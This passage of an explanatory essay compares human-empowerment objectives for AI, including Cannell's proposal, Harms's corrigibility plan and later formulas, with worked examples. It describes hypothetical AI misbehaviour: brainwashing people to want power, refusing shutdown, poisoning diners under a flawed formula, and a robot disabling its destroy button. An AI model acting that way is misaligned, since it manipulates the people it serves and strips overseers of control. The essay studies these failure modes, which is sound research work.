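Steiner feared that an AI would persuade people, or alter their brains, until they wanted power as an end in itself, so that a decent person and a sadist would end up with the same values. He compared changes in a person's values to water running downhill. Some of it settles in a nearby pond, but many rivers lead to the ocean, and being in the ocean "means forgetting where you started". Cannell answered that the future branches out instead of converging, and that the best path to power depends on who a person is and where they begin. He added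 that an AI that truly sought someone's empowerment would also give them power over the AI.

Byrnes illustrated the worry with two plans. In one, the AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power, so that they gather more for themselves from Tuesday onwards. He did not see how the empowerment formula would score the first plan higher. Cannell replied that a superhuman AI would do better to create the wealth itself than to turn a person into a better earner. That removes one motive for brainwashing, but the AI would still gain by making the person less inclined to spend. Cannell partly accepts this. He says the AI would have no incentive to change people's long-term values, but may have one to change their discount rate to match its own. In the earlier example of the holiday and the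 course, that change alone would make the person give up the holiday.

Byrnes connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure strongly. People enjoy friendship for its own sake, and friends also make them more powerful, so friendship and empowerment usually increase together. Byrnes expects a very capable AI to find cases where they don't. It might set up a system of automatic contracts that coordinates people better than trust does, then remove people's feelings of trust and friendship because those feelings no longer serve a purpose. Byrnes would think this bad even if it made people more powerful.

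Cannell thinks the convergence premise makes Goodhart's law a minor problem here. But even if the premise holds, it covers friendship only as a means of getting other things. He also argues that when evolution selected for reproduction in long-lived animals, it was mostly selecting for power, and that this produced curiosity, fun and the rest of human psychology. He expects further pressure towards empowerment to preserve most of that psychology, though he admits that an AI which optimised only for empowerment might eventually remove some human values.

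Steiner thought this confused what is empowering with what is most empowering. He compared it to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's claim that human values would follow from seeking data that is surprisingly easy to compress. Music is compressible, but an AI that searched for the most surprising compressible data would not compose music. Status and friendship likewise give people more power than their opposites do, but an AI that began from power alone would have no reason to arrive at them.

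Cannell's main safeguard is that the AI must keep a person recognisably the same, because to estimate their power in 20 years it has to find them in its prediction of the future. Steiner accepted that this was a reasonable way to build the AI, but said that the AI would treat identity as a limit to work around and would still prefer the most power-hungry version of the person that met its standard of sameness.

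Cannell is right that any design needs such a limit, because an AI that tried to satisfy people's wants could also cheat by giving them wants that are easier to satisfy. But someone has to define that limit and decide whether a person who no longer cares about their friends is still the same person. Deciding that requires knowing which desires matter most to people, and Cannell had hoped that an AI could manage without such detailed knowledge.

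### Information is not control

A commenter on Cannell's essay thought the formula was "fatally flawed", even if developers could get an AI to follow it. The AI could force a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Each different action would lead to a different universe, so the person's empowerment would be at its maximum. But they would not know which action led to which universe, so they would be unlikely to choose a good one.

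A smaller version has eight buttons, each leading to a different outcome, so empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If someone removes the labels and shuffles the wiring, each button still leads to a different outcome. An observer who knew the new wiring could still work out from the outcome which button the person had pressed, so the capacity is still 3 bits.

| Arrangement | Empowerment | Chance of getting the outcome the person wants |
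|---|---|---|
| Eight labelled buttons | 3 bits | 100% |
| Eight shuffled buttons without labels | 3 bits | 12.5% |
| Seven labelled buttons, without a dangerous one | 2.81 bits | 100%, unless they want the dangerous outcome |

An AI that maximises empowerment has no reason to prefer the labelled buttons to the shuffled ones. It would choose sixteen shuffled buttons (4 bits) over eight labelled ones (3 bits). People could learn a fixed wiring by trial and error if they could press more than once, but they get only one press when the box decides the fate of the universe.

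The result depends on whose knowledge the calculation uses. The figure of 3 bits is based on the buttons' actual wiring. If the AI used the person's uncertainty instead, every button would lead to each of the eight outcomes with probability one in eight, and the capacity would be zero. That is the right answer for the shuffled buttons, but it brings back the problem of the lever in the locked room, where a lie counts as power if the person believes it.

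Cannell did not answer this comment. His remedy for the cryptocurrency example, leaving out actions that people cannot feasibly take, would not be enough here because all eight buttons are easy to press. Elsewhere in the comments he says that an AI would probably have to account for a person's actual ability to plan. This comes closer to meeting the objection, but it is a different quantity from channel capacity, so the objection still applies to his formula. Later proposals revise the measure to address it.

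The commenter also objected that people may prefer to limit their own power. They may want others to have some, fear that power would corrupt them, or want to be sure they can't destroy the sun with a typo. In the button example, removing the dangerous button lowers the person's empowerment from 3 bits to log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. Removing an option can never raise channel capacity, because the person could always have chosen not to use it.

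In another LessWrong discussion, a critic gave Cannell examples of such limits, including fences at the top of stairs, restrictions on dangerous drugs and electrical sockets that keep fingers away from live wires. Cannell replied that these limits increase empowerment in the long run, because death, disability and addiction destroy far more options than a fence does. The critic answered that this follows only if people make mistakes, since a perfectly rational person would not fall down the stairs or become addicted by accident. The critic argued that an AI would therefore need a model of human irrationality to tell empowering limits from disempowering ones, and thought building that model contained most of the difficulty of alignment.

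Cannell denied that the AI needs such a model. He said a child may not understand why a fence is there, but the AI should calculate the child's empowerment from its own better understanding of the world, which includes the danger of falling.

Even if the AI knows that a fall would be fatal, it also has to estimate how often people would fall by mistake. Suppose that pressing the dangerous button would leave a person with zero empowerment. If q is the chance that they will press it by mistake, their expected empowerment afterwards is 3(1 − q) bits with the button in place and 2.81 bits without it, so removing the button is better only if q is above about 6.4%.

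The critic may have overstated how hard this is. An AI could learn from accident records how often children fall down stairs without any theory of why people act against their own interests. But if it relied only on such predictions, it would treat a mountaineer like a child on the stairs, since mountaineers also fall. The mountaineer knows and accepts the danger, but an AI that considers only the chance of a fall and the options a fall would destroy has no reason to allow the climb.

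## Later proposals that change whose power counts and what it is for

Proposals from 2024 onwards still aim to give people power but are more specific about which power an AI should give them. This answers some objections to Cannell's version but brings back judgements about values that Cannell had hoped an AI could do without.

### Power to correct the AI

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let people correct, redirect or stop it, and to help them do so. In *0. CAST*, Harms (2024) argues that developers should make this an AI's only goal, a plan called Corrigibility as Singular Target, or CAST. The AI serves a principal, the person or group with the authority to correct it. It tries to give the principal the power to find and fix the AI's flaws, not power in general.

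Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, give the example of an AI that finds a refrigerator door open. The AI closes the door and tells the principal, because the principal can reopen the door if closing it was a mistake, but nobody can undo the damage if the food spoils. But if the principal orders the AI to throw away everything in the pantry and it gives the tins to a food bank instead, it is not corrigible, because it is pursuing an aim of its own.

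CAST avoids the objection about people using up their power. If the principal tells the AI to spend a tenth of their savings on a party, the AI may check that they mean it, but refusing would take away one of their main ways of correcting it. The AI has no separate goal for how much money the principal has next year.

Cannell thought corrigibility was useful only if an AI started with the wrong goal, so an AI with a sufficient goal of human empowerment would not need it. Harms thinks human empowerment is the wrong goal. An AI that pursued it might decide that its principal would be most powerful as the superintelligent dictator of a galaxy, and refuse to be switched off until it had made them one. Harms also fears that such an AI would remove a person's love of lazy Sunday afternoons, and that the person would then have the power to restore that love but might no longer want to.

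Harms wants corrigibility to be the only goal because almost any other goal gives an AI a reason to resist being switched off. A nearly corrigible AI might help its developers fix its remaining flaws. Harms called this an "attractor basin", picturing the AI rolling downhill towards full corrigibility. In November 2025 Harms wrote that this image made the process look too easy, since a small improvement in behaviour might require a completely different design.

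### A formula for power, and its failure

Harms also proposed a formula for the principal's power. Let v and v′ be two sets of values the principal might hold, picked independently from a fixed distribution that gives simple values more weight. In surroundings x, the principal's power is

power(x) = E[ v(d) ] − E[ v(d′) ]

Here d is the outcome when the principal acts on v, d′ is the outcome when they act on v′, and E is the average over these possibilities. Both terms evaluate the outcome using v, and the rest of the world responds as if the principal's values were v′. This is meant to ensure that the principal's values affect the outcome only through the principal's actions.

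Harms imagines a queen who rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite dish 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each other dish 15% of the time, her meals average 44.5. If her orders were based on random tastes, the average would be 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31. Perfectly reliable servants would raise it to about 57. But if the servants read her body language and bring pizza whatever she orders, her power is zero, even though she always gets her favourite meal.

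The formula would still let an AI change the principal's values if that increased the principal's power. Harms therefore multiplies the gain in power by a similarity score. The score compares the values the principal is likely to have under the AI's plan with those they would have if the AI did nothing. It is 1 if the two match and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

This penalises a good philosophy lesson as well as brainwashing, since both can change what a person values. It could also stop the AI from protecting someone against a propagandist, because the propagandist would have changed that person's values if the AI had done nothing. Harms acknowledged the score was too crude but had no better one. A commenter had hoped corrigibility would remove the need for an AI to understand human values, and asked how the AI could avoid manipulating them without that understanding. Harms conceded that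 the AI would need at least a rough understanding.

The subtracted term has a worse fault. Suppose a diner is equally likely to prefer soup or salad, and rates the preferred dish at 100 and the other at 0. The waiter can see the preference from the diner's face, and can also serve poison, which every diner rates at −100.

| Waiter's policy | First term | Second term | Diner's power |
|---|---|---|---|
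| Always bring what the diner orders | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Bring the order if it conflicts with the diner's face, otherwise serve poison | 0 | −100 | 100 |

The first term combines an order based on v with a face that shows v′, so the order and the face match only half the time. In the second term they always match, so the malicious waiter always serves poison. Subtracting this terrible result makes the diner look more powerful. Real diners usually order what they like, so the higher-scoring policy would poison them.

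Harms discovered this flaw in November 2025 and withdrew the formula, adding a note to *0. CAST* that it had "failed catastrophically". Dropping the subtracted term would remove the reward for poisoning people. But if the principal's instructions were ambiguous, the AI could then gain by doing what most possible principals would want, which might include gathering power for itself.

Harms had warned from the start against making the formula central to an AI's training, and preferred to train on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour. But five months before the withdrawal, Potham and Harms had included a reward based on such a formula among five possible training methods. Their paper is a research plan without results. They propose training models of various sizes and testing whether corrigibility survives as the models become more capable. In an interview with the podcast host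 Robert Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed.

CAST does not depend on the formula, but an AI that serves its principal this faithfully would also serve a bad one. In one of Harms's examples, the principal orders the AI to kill a burglar, and the AI suggests disabling the burglar instead but obeys when the principal insists. Harms calls corrigible AI extremely vulnerable to misuse and says a superintelligent version must answer only to wise representatives. A reviewer who otherwise praised the proposal worried that it would give too much power to a few people.

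Potham and Harms suggest certifying principals, auditing how they use the AI and making them legally liable for that use. They also suggest technical limits that would stop an AI from doing certain harmful things whatever its principal says. Someone other than the principal would have to choose those limits, and building them into the AI's motives would give it a second goal, which CAST rules out.

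### Power to reach goals a person might have

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, return to power in general but measure it by the goals a person could reach. They reject channel capacity because it does not measure whether people can attain their goals, ignores human error, and provides no way to combine the power of several people. Heitzig also co-wrote the paper with the seven idle switches.

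Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of conditions that a good measure should satisfy. A goal is a set of states of the world that a person might want to bring about. Let C(g) be the probability that the person would reach goal g if they had it, discounted for delay. The person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

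The sum covers every goal on a list of possible goals, whether or not the person has it. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals the person can achieve reliably. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

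The eight labelled buttons again score 3 bits if we ignore delay, but the eight shuffled ones score log₂(8 × 1/64) = −3 bits. An AI that used this measure would therefore have a reason to label the buttons.

To calculate C, the AI needs a model of how people behave when they have a given goal. The model can include mistakes, habits and beliefs about what other people will do. Heitzig and Potham illustrate its effect with an AI that decides how many options to offer someone, where each option meets a different goal. If the person has k options, they pick the one they want with probability

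e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how reliably they choose. When ζ is 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1. For a person with β = 3, the results are:

| Options | Chance of choosing the right one | Power to reach goals | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

An AI that maximises channel capacity would offer as many options as possible, while one that maximises this measure would offer about 19. Even then, the person would choose wrongly almost half the time. A larger ζ would favour fewer options, so whoever sets it must judge how much variety to give up for reliability. The measure also depends on a model of human error, something Cannell had said an AI could do without.

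The objection about spending power is weaker here but still applies. C depends on what the AI itself would do, so if the AI would always prevent a party, the person has less power now because they cannot reach that goal. But the AI also values the person's later power, and blocking one goal may reduce their current power very little. If someone can reach 1,000 goals with certainty, removing one reduces their power by about 0.0014 bits, even if it is the only goal they care about.

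Someone also has to choose the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a goal with many variations could count many times. One alternative they describe avoids the list by treating every possible state of the world as a goal. But the idle switches would then matter again, because each arrangement of them would be a goal.

### Sharing power among people

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

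P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum covers everyone and I is each person's individual power. The number ξ (xi) sets how strongly the AI favours people with little power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people each have 1 bit. If the AI takes away one person's last bit, no increase in the other person's power can make up for it. With two other people, however, large enough increases can outweigh the loss. Raising ξ to 2 protects the last bit against gains to as many as three others.

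The AI also has to weigh present power against future power, and certain gains against risky ones. Heitzig and Potham choose settings that favour steady, predictable power over time. They acknowledge that some people may find their strong aversion to inequality extreme, and defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights. Cannell had said little about such questions of distribution.

Their AI chooses actions with probabilities proportional to 2^(βQ), where an action's score, Q, is the long-term human power the AI expects from it. This β sets how strongly the AI favours high scores. If β is 5, an action that scores one bit higher than another is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham use this soft maximisation because their measure almost certainly leaves out some aspects of power, and full maximisation might push those to harmful extremes, a danger described by Goodhart's law. Soft maximisation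 gives only limited protection, because the AI would still almost always choose a harmful action that wrongly scored ten bits above every alternative.

In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested a version of the measure in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. The robot did not know the goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The test resembles the earlier experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues. It does not show how the measure handles mistakes by real people or conflicts between them.

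The 2026 analysis found less reassuring behaviour when a robot could disable its own pause and destroy buttons. The robot would usually disable the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently reduce the person's power. In a numerical example, the person had 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot left the pause button working only if it expected the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. CAST would require the AI to accept both kinds of shutdown.

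Heitzig and Potham also warn that their AI might mislead people about how others will behave if doing so helps them coordinate and reach more goals. They suggest penalizing such deception.

### Power to reach goals a person is likely to have

In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues introduced "effective empowerment", which measures how much information a person's actual actions carry about later states of the world, rather than how much the most informative actions could carry. They also developed a way to learn this quantity from data and used it to train assistants in simple grid worlds and video games.

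Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help people write code. Programmers complain that these assistants start well but then guess what the program should do, leaving them to find and fix the wrong part. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make.

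The training signal comes from existing programs written by people. The method picks a random point in a program and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the original text that follows, up to each possible stopping point. It then trains the assistant to write the longest stretch of that text whose total probability stays above a threshold. For example, if the model gives the next four pieces of text probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the first three together have a probability of 0.77, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop.

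Predictable actions carry little information, so someone typing routine code has low effective empowerment at that moment. The assistant finishes the routine part so that they sooner reach a point where their choice matters. Ellis and colleagues assume that programmers would accept the text they wrote themselves, so nobody has to rate the assistant's suggestions.

They first tested the method with a larger language model playing the programmer. On difficult coding problems, their assistants raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over assistants trained in a standard way to imitate human code. They then asked 18 people to compare an empowerment assistant with a strong alternative. Fourteen (78%) preferred the empowerment assistant, and a result at least this strong in its favor would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015). It made 38% fewer suggestions,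 but participants accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

The 2026 conference summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* suggests that people like an assistant that does the easy work and leaves them the interesting part. They may also just prefer fewer interruptions and more accurate suggestions, regardless of the theory behind them.

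These results support Cannell's claim that an AI can help someone without first working out exactly what they want. But they provide little evidence about the dispute over advanced AI. The assistant cannot save up the programmer's resources or change their tastes, and the programmer can reject anything it writes. The assistant also learns to reproduce predictable text instead of searching for ways to raise a score, so the study does not test what happens when a capable AI optimises strongly for human empowerment.

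Ellis and colleagues' method also relies on the habits of the programmers who wrote its training code, instead of asking each user about their goals. An assistant trained on common code may guess badly for someone with an unusual purpose, or finish the routine part for a student who wanted to practise it.

### When helping one person harms another

The coding assistant's objective includes only the programmer's power, with nothing separate for the people whose data the finished program will handle. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) examines the same problem in grid worlds where an assistant serves one of two people. An assistant trained to empower its user could reduce the other person's influence over their surroundings and ability to obtain rewards.

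For example, an assistant might be able to move a heavy box away from its user and into a bystander's path. This would increase the number of cells the user can reach from 6 to 13 and reduce the bystander's from 13 to 3. The user would gain 1.12 bits of empowerment and the bystander would lose 2.12, but an assistant that counts only the user's power would still move the box.

An assistant that maximized the sum of the two people's empowerment would leave the box where it was. An assistant that used Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 1 and treated each reachable cell as a goal would also leave it there, because moving it would lower P from 2.04 to 1.29 bits. In the 2025 experiments, training the assistant to raise both people's empowerment reduced the harm to the bystander but also reduced the user's reward. A household robot that protected visitors this way would sometimes be less useful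 to its owner, so its builder has to decide how much the visitors' power should count.
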